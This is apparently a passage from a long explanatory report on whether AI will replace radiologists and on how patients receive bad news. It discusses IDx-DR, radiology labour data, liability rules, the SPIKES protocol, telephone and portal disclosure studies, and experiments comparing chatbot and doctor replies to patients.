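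IDx-DR, made by the American company Digital Diagnostics, is one of the few systems that read images without a doctor reviewing them. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. A staff member at a primary care clinic photographs the patient's retinas, and the software decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist.

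The trial that led to its authorisation included 900 people with diabetes. Sánchez gives the sensitivity as 87.2% and the specificity as 90.7%. If 1,000 patients were tested and 100 of them had the disease, the software would refer 87 of the 100 and miss 13. It would also wrongly refer about 84 of the 900 healthy patients, so only about half of the people it sent to a specialist would have the disease. This would be alarming for a cancer diagnosis, but here a false alarm leads to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have regularly anyway, and the specialist corrects the error. A missed case is more serious, but retinopathy usually develops slowly enough for a later test to catch it.

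The FDA's conditions also keep the task narrow. The patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and the photographs must be at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare, small pupils or poor focus spoil them, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye-care professional. These conditions resemble the rules for autoverification in the laboratory.

Digital Diagnostics includes product liability insurance in its contract, and Mousa reports that the company will reimburse a clinic for damages from a wrong reading if the clinic used the device according to its label. Since 2021, American doctors have had a billing code for retinal images that software analyses at the point of care, and Medicare pays for the analysis. By contrast, the only billing code that West found among ten radiology products also required human work.

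IDx-DR is therefore good evidence that law and payers can accept an autonomous reader, but weaker evidence that the software has displaced anyone. A family doctor's clinic usually has no eye specialist to replace, and without the software many patients would probably need an appointment elsewhere and never go. It is harder to make the case for replacing a person who already reads the images.

### Hinton's forecast ten years later

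Ten years ago, in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do a better job within five years, or ten at most.

The employment half of the forecast was wrong. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10% over the decade. By Mousa's count, American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than in 2024. In May 2026 the recruitment platform RadBoard.io listed 7,469 open radiology jobs, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. If programmes had followed Hinton's advice, hospitals that already cannot fill their posts would also lack the doctors who started training in 2016.

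Pay has also risen. The $571,000 average for 2025 comes from a survey by Medscape, a medical news company, which reported a 9% increase over the previous year. Mousa gives an average of $520,000, more than 48% above the 2015 figure, but doesn't name the survey. The two averages probably do not conflict. A 9% rise to $571,000 implies an average of about $524,000 the year before, so Mousa's figure may come from the previous edition of the same survey.

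Hinton's forecast was much more accurate about image analysis alone, which he said in 2025 was all he had been talking about. He also said that radiologists would work with AI in future. Hundreds of products now match or beat radiologists on particular findings in benchmark tests, and in the MASAI trial, screening with AI support found more cancers with far less human reading. But a forecast about image analysis alone doesn't justify advising people to stop training as radiologists, because that advice assumed that reading images was most of the job or that nothing else required a radiologist.

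### How much of the day is reading?

People usually reply to Hinton by citing a 2012 finding that hospital radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. That figure leaves out radiologists who read from home or for a teleradiology company, for whom the question matters most. Watts's estimate of the share of time spent on interpretation is nearly twice as high.

In Mousa's account of the study, radiologists spent the other 64% of their time overseeing examinations, talking to treating doctors, teaching trainees and technologists, and checking orders and adjusting scanning protocols. They spoke to patients only "occasionally". Mousa does not say how much time each activity took, but most of the list is technical work or conversation with colleagues, and little of it is relational work in the sense relevant to the common prediction.

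The effect of AI on a radiologist's output depends heavily on this share. Suppose reading takes 36 units of a 100-unit day and every scan brings its usual amount of other work. If AI halves the reading time, the same work takes 18 + 64 = 82 units. This frees 18% of the day, and a radiologist who fills it with more of the same work gets through 100/82, or about 1.22, times as much. If AI does all the reading, the work takes 64 units and output rises to 100/64, or about 1.56, times as much. The 90% in the last row is an assumption for a radiologist who reads remotely all day.

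| Share of the day spent reading | Gain in output if AI halves reading time | Gain in output if AI does all the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 36% (hospital staff, 2012) | 22% | 56% |
| 67% (Watts) | 50% | 203% |
| 90% (assumed remote reader) | 82% | 900% |

These gains are calculated as if all the other work grows in proportion to the number of scans. Some of it does, such as checking orders, but teaching trainees does not. If none of the other work grew, halving the reading time would let the hospital radiologist read twice as many scans, not 22% more.

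More output per radiologist means fewer radiologists only if the number of scans stays the same. According to a *Journal of the American College of Radiology* figure that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Another seven years of this growth would cancel the 22% gain from halving reading time. The 56% gain would last about 14 years, since 1.25 × 1.25 is 1.56. If demand did not grow, the 56% gain would let hospitals do the same work with 36% fewer radiologists.

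Faster reading may raise demand for imaging, as it did when hospitals replaced film with digital images. Within a year, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital were 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT. In American emergency departments, the median wait for an X-ray report on a discharged patient fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors responded by ordering more scans. Imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and whole-body CT, previously rare for trauma patients, became common. Scanners also improved in those years, so faster reading was only part of the reason for the increase.

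Demand for scans must have a limit. Patients have only so much to scan, and insurers can refuse to pay. A remote reader whose output rose tenfold would need ten times as many scans to stay busy, which is hard to imagine. Demand convincingly explains why hospitals kept hiring during the first decade of AI, but it is a much weaker reason to expect them to keep hiring in the next.

### Why hospitals still need radiologists

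The explanation closest to the common prediction is that radiologists survive because of their relational duties. These duties may well matter for breast and interventional radiologists, but they cannot explain the demand for the rest. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a computer "can't hold a patient's hand when they're crying", but Reincke is an interventional radiologist and performs procedures on patients, which most radiologists do not. If contact with patients protected the profession, radiologists who never meet patients should have lost work first. Instead, remote reading has grown and companies are buying teleradiology firms.

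Weak performance outside the laboratory explains more. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a hospital uses a model on its own patients instead of the data its makers tested it on. Among models the FDA reviewed in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Training sets also tend to leave out blurred images and ambiguous cases. One radiologist told Mousa about a tool that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because both look bright on the scan.

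Human readers also do worse in tests than in clinics, which makes the software look better. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on AI in breast imaging, notes that in studies, AI beat radiologists reading a prepared set of mammograms but only matched them on consecutive women from real screening programmes. In another study, the accuracy of 27 mammogram readers on a test set had essentially no correlation with their accuracy on actual patients.

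Most products also look for only one finding in one kind of scan, and about 60% of them concern stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of American imaging. A radiologist who wanted AI's opinion on every scan in a day would have to consult dozens of models. Systems such as First Read, which draft a full report, are meant to solve this problem, so narrow coverage is probably a temporary obstacle. In mammography, AI already does at least as well as one human reader, so accuracy is a poor explanation for why radiologists remain there.

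Rules on signatures and payment apply even where the software is good enough. Medicare and Medicaid, its counterpart for poorer Americans, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. A European breast-screening programme with two readers can remove one and still have a radiologist's decision on every image. American screening normally uses one reader, so it cannot cut readings the way Sweden did. To cut any, an American hospital would have to let software clear some women by itself, which no trial has tested.

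Even if Medicare dropped its requirement, liability would still be an obstacle. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of malpractice payouts in the United States, and insurers fear that faulty software could injure many patients at once. Mousa reports that standard contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer, Berkley, sells a clause titled "Absolute AI Exclusion". Firm B, the Indian teleradiology company, failed for much the same reason, although its readers were qualified doctors. Digital Diagnostics avoided the problem by taking on the risk itself, which is easier for a company with one narrow product than for one that offers to read everything.

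Neither rising scan volumes nor the signature rules alone would have produced today's shortage of radiologists. The rules require a minimum amount of a radiologist's time for every scan, so the total time required rises with the number of scans. If demand had stayed flat, hospitals could have cut staff as AI made each reading faster, even with mandatory signatures. Without the rules, hospitals might have handed some of the growth to software, at least for the simplest scans.

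### The case for replacing readers now

Some hospital leaders think regulation is the only remaining obstacle to using AI in place of many radiologists. Mitchell Katz, a doctor who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a panel in March 2026 that his system could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" if it took on the regulatory challenge. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready* attributes his interest largely to the rising cost of radiologists. Tech Newsday's *NYC hospital chief says AI could take over some radiology work* (2026) describes his plan to have AI read images first and a radiologist look only if something seems abnormal.

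Companies selling AI mostly make more cautious claims. The "AI-native" radiology practices in WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) claim to make radiologists more efficient and, in some cases, to diagnose patients better. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the idea of replacing the profession never made sense. A company that sells software to radiologists has an obvious reason to say this, as a hospital chief does to hope for cheaper image reading.

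Radiologists called Katz's remarks "dangerous" and "naive", according to *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*. The same article cites Stanford researchers who found that AI imaging tools can invent diagnoses for X-rays they never analysed. This is a serious defect in a system that would work alone, but a mammography program that produces a score can invent much less than a model that writes prose. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* argues that Katz's plan would shift risk from hospitals to patients.

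Katz's plan is closer to the Norwegian proposal than to MASAI, in which a radiologist saw every image. The proposal is plausible for mammograms, where the estimated loss of 2.7% of detectable cancers is small enough to justify a randomised trial. There is much less evidence for chest X-rays, which Katz also mentioned and where a "normal" result has to rule out many diseases at once. His plan would also remove the most important check, because radiologists who see only the scans that AI flags as abnormal can correct its false alarms but would never see the cancers it missed.

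## Delivering bad news in person, by phone and online

Even if software could read every mammogram, someone or something would still have to tell a woman that she has cancer. The common prediction is that this has to be a person. But many hospitals already give results by telephone, and in the United States patients often read theirs online before a doctor has called. Research on these practices mostly predates AI, but it helps to distinguish whether patients may want a human messenger from whether they may want that person in the same room.

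### The six steps of SPIKES

Doctors have not always told cancer patients the truth. According to *SPIKES* (Baile, Buckman and colleagues, 2000), most American physicians surveyed from 1950 to 1970 considered it inhumane to disclose the diagnosis. By 1982, 96% of Americans surveyed said they would want to know if they had cancer. The paper's SPIKES protocol, written for cancer doctors, is now the best-known method for giving bad news. The table lists its six steps and marks whether each mainly gives information or responds to the person.

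| Step | What the clinician does | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Rehearses, finds a private place, sits down, lets the patient choose who else is there | Respond to the person |
| Perception | Asks what the patient already understands | Respond to the person |
| Invitation | Asks how much the patient wants to hear | Respond to the person |
| Knowledge | Warns that bad news is coming, then gives the facts | Pass on information |
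| Emotion | Notices the patient's reaction and answers it | Respond to the person |
| Strategy and summary | Agrees a plan and clears up misunderstandings | Both |

The knowledge step is the only one in which the clinician mainly passes on information, and even there they have to adapt to the patient. Baile and colleagues advise doctors to say "spread" instead of "metastasized", give the facts in small pieces and check regularly that the patient has understood.

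The emotion step is the most demanding. The clinician notices a feeling, identifies it, works out its cause and, after a pause, says something that connects the feeling to its cause. If a patient cries on hearing that chemotherapy has stopped working, the doctor might move closer, offer a tissue and say that he wishes the news were better. When Baile and colleagues polled the audience at a cancer conference in 1998, 52% expected this step to be the hardest, while 7% chose giving the information.

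A clinician can follow all six steps by telephone, but cannot offer a tissue or see that a silent patient is in tears. A result posted online covers only the knowledge step, without the warning, plain words or pauses that step calls for.

In psychological experiments, however, people who had to deliver bad news felt anxious, feared that the recipient would think badly of them and became reluctant to deliver it. Baile and colleagues warn that doctors who are uncomfortable giving bad news may avoid discussing a poor prognosis, sound too optimistic or continue harsh treatment after it has stopped being useful.

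### Does following the steps help patients?

SPIKES plausibly helps patients, but there is little direct evidence that it does. Baile and colleagues reported that oncologists, trainees and students who learned the protocol felt more confident about giving bad news, but a confident doctor can still upset or confuse patients. McCollom and Tsang (2026), in *Reflecting on 25 years of SPIKES*, describe its wide use in teaching and measurable improvements in clinicians after training. They also call the human connection it fosters "irreplaceable", but they do not compare it with any possible replacement.

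*Differences in the Communication of Cancer Diagnoses by Different Health Professionals* uses patients' reports to compare how closely oncologists, other specialists and family doctors followed the SPIKES protocol. It also examines whether patients' satisfaction with their oncologist's communication affects their anxiety, depression and quality of life. Any link is hard to interpret because good communication may help patients, but patients who are already depressed may also judge their doctors more harshly.

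The protocol is hard to apply in emergency departments, where staff often meet the patient for the first time, in noisy surroundings with little privacy. Yet in some health systems as many as half of cancer diagnoses are first made there. *Understanding delivery of bad news in the emergency department* (Johnson, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 156 publications from 26 countries and identified 25 communication frameworks, most of them from cancer care and only three developed for emergency departments. Researchers mainly measured clinicians' confidence. Few asked patients or families, and none followed them over the long term.

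SPIKES is therefore good evidence of what experienced doctors think a disclosure should include, but weak evidence that patients do worse without it or with a messenger who is not a doctor. The emergency departments also show that a conversation may be rushed or lack privacy even with a human in the room.

### Bad news by telephone

Experts long advised doctors to give bad news in person whenever possible. Mueller, Beck and colleagues (2023), in *The Disclosure of Bad News Over the Phone vs. in Person*, collected 11 studies that compared the two, including four randomised trials. Average anxiety scores were 0.10 standard deviations higher among patients who got the news by phone (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.35). The difference in depression was also 0.10 (−0.30 to 0.49), and symptoms of post-traumatic stress were almost identical. None of the differences was statistically significant.

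These estimates rest on fewer than 300 patients, so they cannot rule out a moderate rise in depression. In one of the trials, people learned that they carried a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. After a year, those told by phone had more symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress than those told in person. Their average depression scores were still well below the level that would concern a clinician.

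Only one of the randomised trials, from Denmark, concerned an actual cancer diagnosis. Doctors there had already phoned the patients about their symptoms and scans, and had seen them in person for the biopsy, before the patients were randomised to hear the result by phone or in person. Four weeks later the two groups had similar levels of anxiety and depression. But 151 of the 492 eligible patients declined randomisation, and 105 of those chose the phone. In an American trial of genetic testing, by contrast, 208 people declined to take part because they strongly preferred to hear in person. The Danish patients may have preferred the phone because they were used to getting their news that way.

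Three studies found that patients were less satisfied when told by phone, two found they were more satisfied and three found no difference. How quickly patients got their results may explain some of the variation. In a British study of women who had a breast biopsy, 88% of those told by phone that they had cancer were satisfied, compared with 66% of those told in person. Within a week, 84% of the phone group had their result, compared with 41% of the in-person group. In an American study whose results favoured in-person disclosure, patients were more satisfied when the conversation lasted over ten minutes and covered treatment. Short calls may therefore explain part of the lower satisfaction with the phone.

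In all five studies that measured distress, the callers were genetic counsellors or doctors with training in communication. The results are stronger evidence that bad news needs a skilled messenger than that the messenger needs to be in the room.

### Genetic counselling for breast cancer risk

Larger trials have been done in genetic counselling. Women with a harmful variant of the BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene have a high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. A counsellor explains the risk, helps a woman decide whether to be tested for a variant and, if she is, discusses the result with her. Two American research teams tested whether counsellors could do all of this by phone.

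Marc Schwartz's team recruited women through the genetics programmes of four cancer centres. Kinney, Steffen and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Noninferiority Trial of Telephone Delivery of BRCA1/2 Genetic Counseling*, recruited theirs through Utah's cancer registry and population records. Both studies were non-inferiority trials, like MASAI. The two teams measured distress about cancer with the 15-item Impact of Event Scale and set the non-inferiority limit at four points, a difference that earlier research had treated as clinically important. Telephone counselling met the criterion if the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference in distress was below four points.

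The one-year distress results for Schwartz's trial come from Interrante, Segal and colleagues, in *Randomized Noninferiority Trial of Telephone vs In-Person Genetic Counseling*. The testing rates come from The ASCO Post's *Good Results With Telephone Genetic Counseling for Breast and Ovarian Cancer*.

| Result | Schwartz's trial | Kinney's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Women randomly assigned | 669 | 988 |
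| Difference in distress after a year (phone minus in person) | −2.10 | 0.66 |
| Pessimistic end of the confidence interval | −0.07 | 2.28 |
| Limit for non-inferiority | 4 | 4 |
| Women who took the genetic test, phone group | 84.2% | 27.9% |
| Women who took the genetic test, in-person group | 90.1% | 37.3% |

Phone counselling easily met the standard for being no worse than in-person counselling in both trials. In Schwartz's trial, the women counselled by phone were, if anything, slightly less distressed. They also knew as much after two weeks, with a difference in knowledge scores of 0.03 points when the trial allowed up to one point. Phone counselling cost about $114 less per woman, partly because the sessions were shorter and the women travelled less.

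However, few of these women received bad news. In Schwartz's trial about one in seven learned that she carried a harmful variant, and most of the women tested in Kinney's trial had uninformative results. The trials are strong evidence that counselling by phone is safe, but much weaker evidence that it is safe to tell a woman by phone that she carries a harmful variant. In addition, 122 of the 358 women who declined to join Schwartz's trial said they were not interested in telephone counselling.

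*Virtual Care in Patients with Cancer*, a systematic review, reports that women counselled by phone in Schwartz's trial were less likely to feel supported than those counselled in person (52.9% against 66%). They were also less likely to feel that the counsellor recognised their emotions (55.5% against 68.8%). But they found the phone much more convenient, and 83.1% were very satisfied, against 86.8% of the in-person group. These results bear on Pugh's account of connective labour, because patients seem to value feeling seen, yet the phone group, who felt it less often, were no more distressed and no less informed.

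Lower uptake of testing is the clearest drawback of counselling by phone, though it may have little to do with the relationship between counsellor and patient. A woman in the clinic could give a DNA sample as soon as the session ended, but in Kinney's trial a woman counselled by phone had to wait for a kit to arrive in the post, which gave her time to lose interest, talk to relatives or think about the cost.

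It is also unclear whether more testing would have been better. In Schwartz's trial, people in the phone group who declined testing had a lower risk of carrying a variant than those who were tested, so some of them probably decided sensibly. After a year, 17.8% of the phone group had chosen surgery to reduce their risk, compared with 10.5% of the in-person group. However, *Disparities in uptake of BRCA1/2 genetic testing* warns that telephone counselling may reduce testing among high-risk women from minority groups, who could miss out on its benefits.

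*Knowledge of cancer genetics and attitudes about genetic counseling and testing* describes a newer trial of 866 women at raised risk of breast cancer, some of whom watched online videos and ordered a genetic test directly, without seeing a counsellor first. They scored an average of 8.66 on a 12-point knowledge test, compared with 8.56 for women who had ordinary counselling, and their satisfaction was also non-inferior. The explanation before a genetic test therefore does not seem to need a human, which is encouraging for clinics that now use chatbots for it. However, the women who watched the videos could still choose to see a counsellor after getting their result.

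### The doctor on the robot's screen

In 2019, a human doctor gave Ernest Quintana bad news over video, in a case often told as a story about a robot. Quintana, who was 78 and had chronic lung disease, had arrived by ambulance at the Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California, unable to breathe. According to CBS News' *Fremont Kaiser Patient Told He's Dying Via Tele-Robot Doctor Visit* (2019), a nurse told his granddaughter, who was alone with him, that a doctor would be making rounds. A machine with a video screen then rolled in, and the doctor on the screen explained that Quintana had no working lung left and might not get home. Quintana could not hear well in his right ear and the machine could not reach the other side of the bed, so his granddaughter had to repeat the news to him. He died two days after he was admitted.

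Quintana's daughter said that the hospital could use such a machine for "normal news", but that news like this "should be done by a human being and not a machine". Kaiser replied that the word "robot" was inaccurate because a physician was speaking live. It also said that the visit followed earlier conversations in person and was not used to give the first diagnosis. Its policy was to have a nurse or doctor in the room during such visits. Krasniansky writes in *Navigating Sensitive Hospital Conversations in the Age of Telemedicine* that Quintana allegedly did not get this support.

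A human delivered the news and nobody disputed the prognosis, so the family's anger was about the use of video. Krasniansky notes that they objected to receiving such sensitive news that way, not to telemedicine in general.

It is harder to tell how much the screen contributed to the family's distress, because the visit also went against most of SPIKES. The granddaughter thought the visit was routine, nobody had gathered the family, and the patient could not hear properly. A doctor who gave the news the same way at the bedside might have upset them too. Steve Pantilat, a palliative care specialist who did not know the details of the case, told CBS News that video meetings can be warm and that conversations in person sometimes lack compassion.

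The daughter described a live doctor on a screen as a machine. People who say they want a human, not a machine, to give them bad news may partly mean that they want someone in the room. If so, some of the opposition to AI in these conversations is opposition to distance, and would also apply to a human on a video call.

### Results on the patient portal

A patient portal, the website or app on which patients see their records, can deliver a test result without anyone telling the patient in person or by phone. Since April 2021 a rule under the 21st Century Cures Act has required American health systems to give patients timely, unrestricted access to their electronic health information. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and many systems responded by releasing every test result automatically. OpenNotes' *A new cancer diagnosis is never good* summarises a commentary by Rosenbloom,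 Steitz and DesRoches, who argue that these systems went further than the law requires, because the act removes barriers to information that patients request but does not oblige hospitals to send them every result unasked.

Patients now often see their test results before their doctors do. A research letter in JAMA Oncology, quoted in OncoDaily's *Sheena Bhalla*, found that cancer patients viewed almost 80% of their results before the clinician who ordered them, twice the share five years earlier. For radiology reports in general, the share is 44%, according to Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026). HealthDay's *More than 2 in 3 patients view test results before their doctor* reports a 2024 national survey in which 68.6% of respondents had seen immediately released results before hearing from their clinician. These patients are reading text that radiologists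 and pathologists wrote for other doctors, and some ask a chatbot to explain it.

The largest study of how cancer patients feel about the way they learn their diagnosis is *Patient Perspectives on Electronic Communication of Cancer Diagnoses* (2026), a survey by Sheena Bhalla and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas. They wrote to people diagnosed with cancer between 2019 and 2023, and 2,412 replied. Of these, 84% first heard from their clinical team, including 25% by telephone, and 7% learned from the patient portal.

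In the survey, 75% of respondents said they would want to hear about a future cancer from a clinician, and 23% chose the portal. Only 17% of those who received the survey answered it, and they were older and more often white and married than those who did not. The exact percentages may therefore not hold for all patients, but a majority this large is unlikely to be an artefact of who responded.

The 75% favored hearing the news from a person, but not necessarily in the same room, because UT Southwestern's *Should patients learn they have cancer from an online portal?* (2026) includes telemedicine appointments in the figure.

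Of the 170 people who learned their diagnosis from the portal, 59% were alone, 71% were at home, and 48% searched the internet for more information. Only 14% discussed the result with their clinical team within a day, and 45% within three days, according to AuntMinnie's *Growing number of patients getting cancer diagnosis from portal access*. In SPIKES terms, most of these patients received the knowledge step immediately but had to wait for the steps that follow it.

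### Why people who used the portal prefer it

Preferences differed sharply with how patients had first heard their diagnosis. *Most Patients Prefer to Receive a Cancer Diagnosis From a Doctor* (Lorenz, 2026) reports that 79% of patients who first heard from a physician wanted to hear that way again, and 20% would have preferred the portal. Of those who had learned from the portal, 54% preferred the portal and 42% a clinician. The portal group had only 170 people, so the 54% could easily be several points too high or too low, but the gap between 20% and 54% is far too large to be chance.

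One explanation is that experience changed people's minds. Patients who dreaded the portal may have found it bearable, or been glad to know sooner and react in private. Another is that the two groups differed from the start. Patients who like the portal check it often, so they tend to see the result before the doctor calls, while patients who dislike it may not look.

The survey's figures allow a rough check on the second explanation. About 92 of the 170 patients who learned their result from the portal preferred the portal (54%), as did about 385 of the 1,923 who heard from a clinician (20%). So about 19% of the people who preferred the portal had learned their result there, compared with 4.5% of those who preferred a clinician. If experience had no effect on preference, people who liked the portal would have to be about four times as likely as the others to see their result there first.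 That is quite believable, since AuntMinnie reports that preferences also varied with how often people used the portal.

Some evidence also supports an effect of experience. Mueller and colleagues include an American survey of breast cancer patients who were told the news by phone or in person. Of those told in person, 77% preferred it that way, while 28% of those told by phone would have preferred to hear in person and half had no preference. The clinic probably chose the method more often than the patient did, so self-selection is a less convincing explanation here.

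Random assignment would settle the question, and Schwartz's trial comes closest, although it compared phone with in-person counselling and did not test the portal. In the phone group, 80.9% preferred the phone or had no preference, and in the in-person group, 84.2% preferred in-person counselling or had no preference. This does not show that women came to prefer the method they received, because the same figures would appear if the method had no effect and about 19% of women always preferred to meet in person, 16% always preferred the phone and 65% did not mind. The trial also left out women who felt strongly enough about the method to refuse to take part.

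Self-selection probably explains most of the gap in the Dallas survey, and experience explains some of it. Whichever matters more, the survey suggests that learning from a screen suits people less well than hearing from a person, because 42% of portal learners would switch to a clinician, while 20% of those told by a physician would switch to the portal. The survey does not support the idea that most people who learn from a screen find it unbearable.

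### Wanting results at once

Earlier research seems to contradict the Dallas survey. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, a 2026 review, cites a national survey in which most American portal users wanted their results as soon as they were available, even before their clinician had reviewed them. In interviews for *Factors Associated With Portal and Telehealth Uptake and Use*, many people found waiting for the clinician to contact them more stressful than seeing the result, even if it might be bad.

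The stakes probably explain the difference. Most test results are not cancer diagnoses, and a person who has a blood test every few months has good reason to want the number immediately. The review also describes patients who supported immediate access to abnormal results but wanted to hear about the most serious ones from a clinician first. One cancer patient in a Canadian hospital, interviewed for *What are you afraid of?*, suggested posting results after the patient has spoken to a doctor, so that they would be less frightening to see.

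This pattern follows the seriousness of the news more closely than it follows the common prediction, since many patients are happy to have no human involved when a result is routine but want one when it is cancer. The prediction is more accurate if it covers only serious news, although even then about a quarter of the Dallas patients preferred the portal.

### Laws that delay release

HealthDay (2026) reports that California, Kentucky and Texas have passed laws allowing a delay before cancer-related and other sensitive results appear on the patient portal. A patient in one of these states may therefore hear a biopsy result from a doctor first, while a patient elsewhere may read the same result at home. The laws govern when results are released and have no effect on who or what interprets the biopsy.

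A delay gives clinicians time to call but doesn't ensure that they will. In the Dallas survey, fewer than half of the patients who learned their results through the portal had spoken to their clinical team within three days. If clinicians kept to that pace, most patients would still not have heard from anyone after a three-day delay, and they would have waited three days longer for their results. A longer delay would give clinicians time to reach more patients but would be worse for those who want to know at once. Rosenbloom and colleagues add that delays reduce patients' control over their own information and may increase the risk that nobody follows up an abnormal result.

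They would prefer to let patients decide when and how the portal notifies them. Dutch portals already offer a similar choice. Most users in one study set a one-day delay for laboratory results, and some later shortened it because they wanted time to prepare for their next appointment. Others chose longer delays because they found the results hard to understand. Patients can make this choice calmly when the doctor orders the test, as SPIKES recommends for the invitation step. The hospital then doesn't have to guess which patients want to hear the news from a person.

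## Experiments in which AI talks to patients

In the studies of telephone calls and patient portals, either a person gave the news or nobody did. Now a machine can also explain a result and answer questions about it. Research on such machines often treats four questions as one: whether they write good replies, whether people think less of the same reply when they learn that AI wrote it, whether patients will tell a machine things they would hide from a doctor, and whether patients will accept a diagnosis from a machine. The answers can differ. For example, a patient may like a chatbot's wording and still want a doctor to explain the biopsy.

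### The quality of the words

In the best-known experiment on quality, Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from an online health forum and compared the doctors' answers there with answers from the chatbot ChatGPT. Clinicians judged the answers without knowing who had written them, and preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of their evaluations. The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52, so some of the preference may have been for length. Doctors may also write less to strangers on a forum than to their own patients.

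Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reviewed this experiment and nine others. None of the ten was a randomised trial. In most of them, the AI answered a stored question rather than exchanging messages with a patient, and somebody then scored the answer for empathy or clarity. The table gives the empathy results of four of the studies and who did the scoring.

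| Source or subject of the questions | Who scored the answers | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online health forum (Ayers and colleagues) | Clinicians | 45.1% of answers empathetic | 4.6% of answers empathetic |
| German question-and-answer website | 64 patients | 4.18 out of 5 | 2.70 out of 5 |
| Inflammatory bowel disease | A panel of evaluators | 3.98 out of 5 | 3.95 out of 5 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 1,133 patients with the disease | 1.38 points higher, on a scale from 10 to 50 | |

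When Richter and colleagues combined the empathy scores of four studies, AI scored about one standard deviation higher than doctors (1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly picked AI answer would score higher than a randomly picked doctor's answer about 76% of the time. The results varied widely between studies. AI was far ahead among the German patients and level with specialists on bowel disease. Among people with multiple sclerosis, its lead was less than 4% of the scale's length, and they were no more satisfied with its answers than with the neurologists'.

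Patients were the judges in two of these studies and also leaned towards AI, so the result does not depend on using clinicians as stand-ins for patients. However, patients in the German study could not identify the few ChatGPT answers that doctors had marked as potentially harmful, and gave them high scores too. The human experts had made more harmful suggestions than the chatbot, so this is a reason to distrust patients' ratings of human advice as well as AI's.

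A second review, *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026), found higher empathy ratings for AI in thirteen studies and for humans in two, both in dermatology. It has the same limits, because its studies used only text and proxy raters. People also want more than warmth from an answer. Richter and colleagues include a Chinese study of questions about autism in which ChatGPT scored highest for empathy, but evaluators preferred the doctors' answers (46.9% against 34.9%), probably because they found those answers more useful.

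Ratings of single written replies are weak evidence of how well AI handles longer conversations. The bowel disease study included some longer exchanges, and in those the evaluators found ChatGPT less empathetic than the doctors, possibly because it missed emotional cues that appeared over several messages. In another study, which its researchers describe in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, people used chatbots to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario. The chatbots often mentioned the right diagnosis, but users did not always notice or remember it, and some users left out important details. Newer models may well do better in longer conversations.

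End-of-life care is probably the most difficult subject in these comparisons. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared explanations written for an intensive care unit by doctors, by AI, and by AI with a doctor's revisions. Thirty health professionals rated them for empathy. An estimated 85.2% of the revised drafts scored 4 or more, compared with 43.0% of the doctors' own texts and 42.1% of the unrevised AI texts. On this evidence, most of the gain came from combining AI with a doctor, though some of it may reflect two rounds of work on the same text.

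### The effect of an AI label

Experiments on the quality of replies usually conceal who wrote them. Labelling experiments keep the reply the same and change only its stated author, which tests Pugh's claim that patients value attention because it comes from a person.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,280 members of the public. Participants read four short exchanges about colonoscopy, acid reflux, agoraphobia (a fear of places that are hard to leave) and giving up smoking. ChatGPT drafted all the answers and a doctor corrected them. Some participants read that the answers came from a doctor, some from AI, and some from a doctor working with AI.

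In the first experiment, the AI label lowered ratings of empathy by 0.27 standard deviations and ratings of reliability by 0.28, but it did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand. Both reductions are small. Someone who saw the doctor's label would rate empathy higher than someone who saw the AI label about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. In the second experiment, which used a representative British sample, people were also less willing to follow advice they thought involved AI.

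Adding a doctor did not remove the penalty, as advice labeled "human + AI" scored as low as advice labeled as AI alone. This is evidence against the idea that people accept AI whenever a clinician answers for the result, but it isn't decisive, because the label doesn't make clear who is in charge. Reis and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted the combination much more when assured that a human would make the decision.

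The second experiment also crudely measured behaviour by letting participants save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the advice. About 19.3% saved it if they thought a doctor ran the platform, 18.5% if they thought it was a chatbot, and 22.9% if they thought it was both. None of these differences was statistically significant. Saving a link takes little effort, so participants may only have been curious, but the chatbot does not seem to have put them off.

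*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) is the best evidence from patients. In late 2023, the researchers surveyed 1,455 members of an advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina, nearly all of them past or current patients. Each person read invented portal messages about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan, with a reply to each. The researchers independently varied who wrote the reply and what participants were told about its author.

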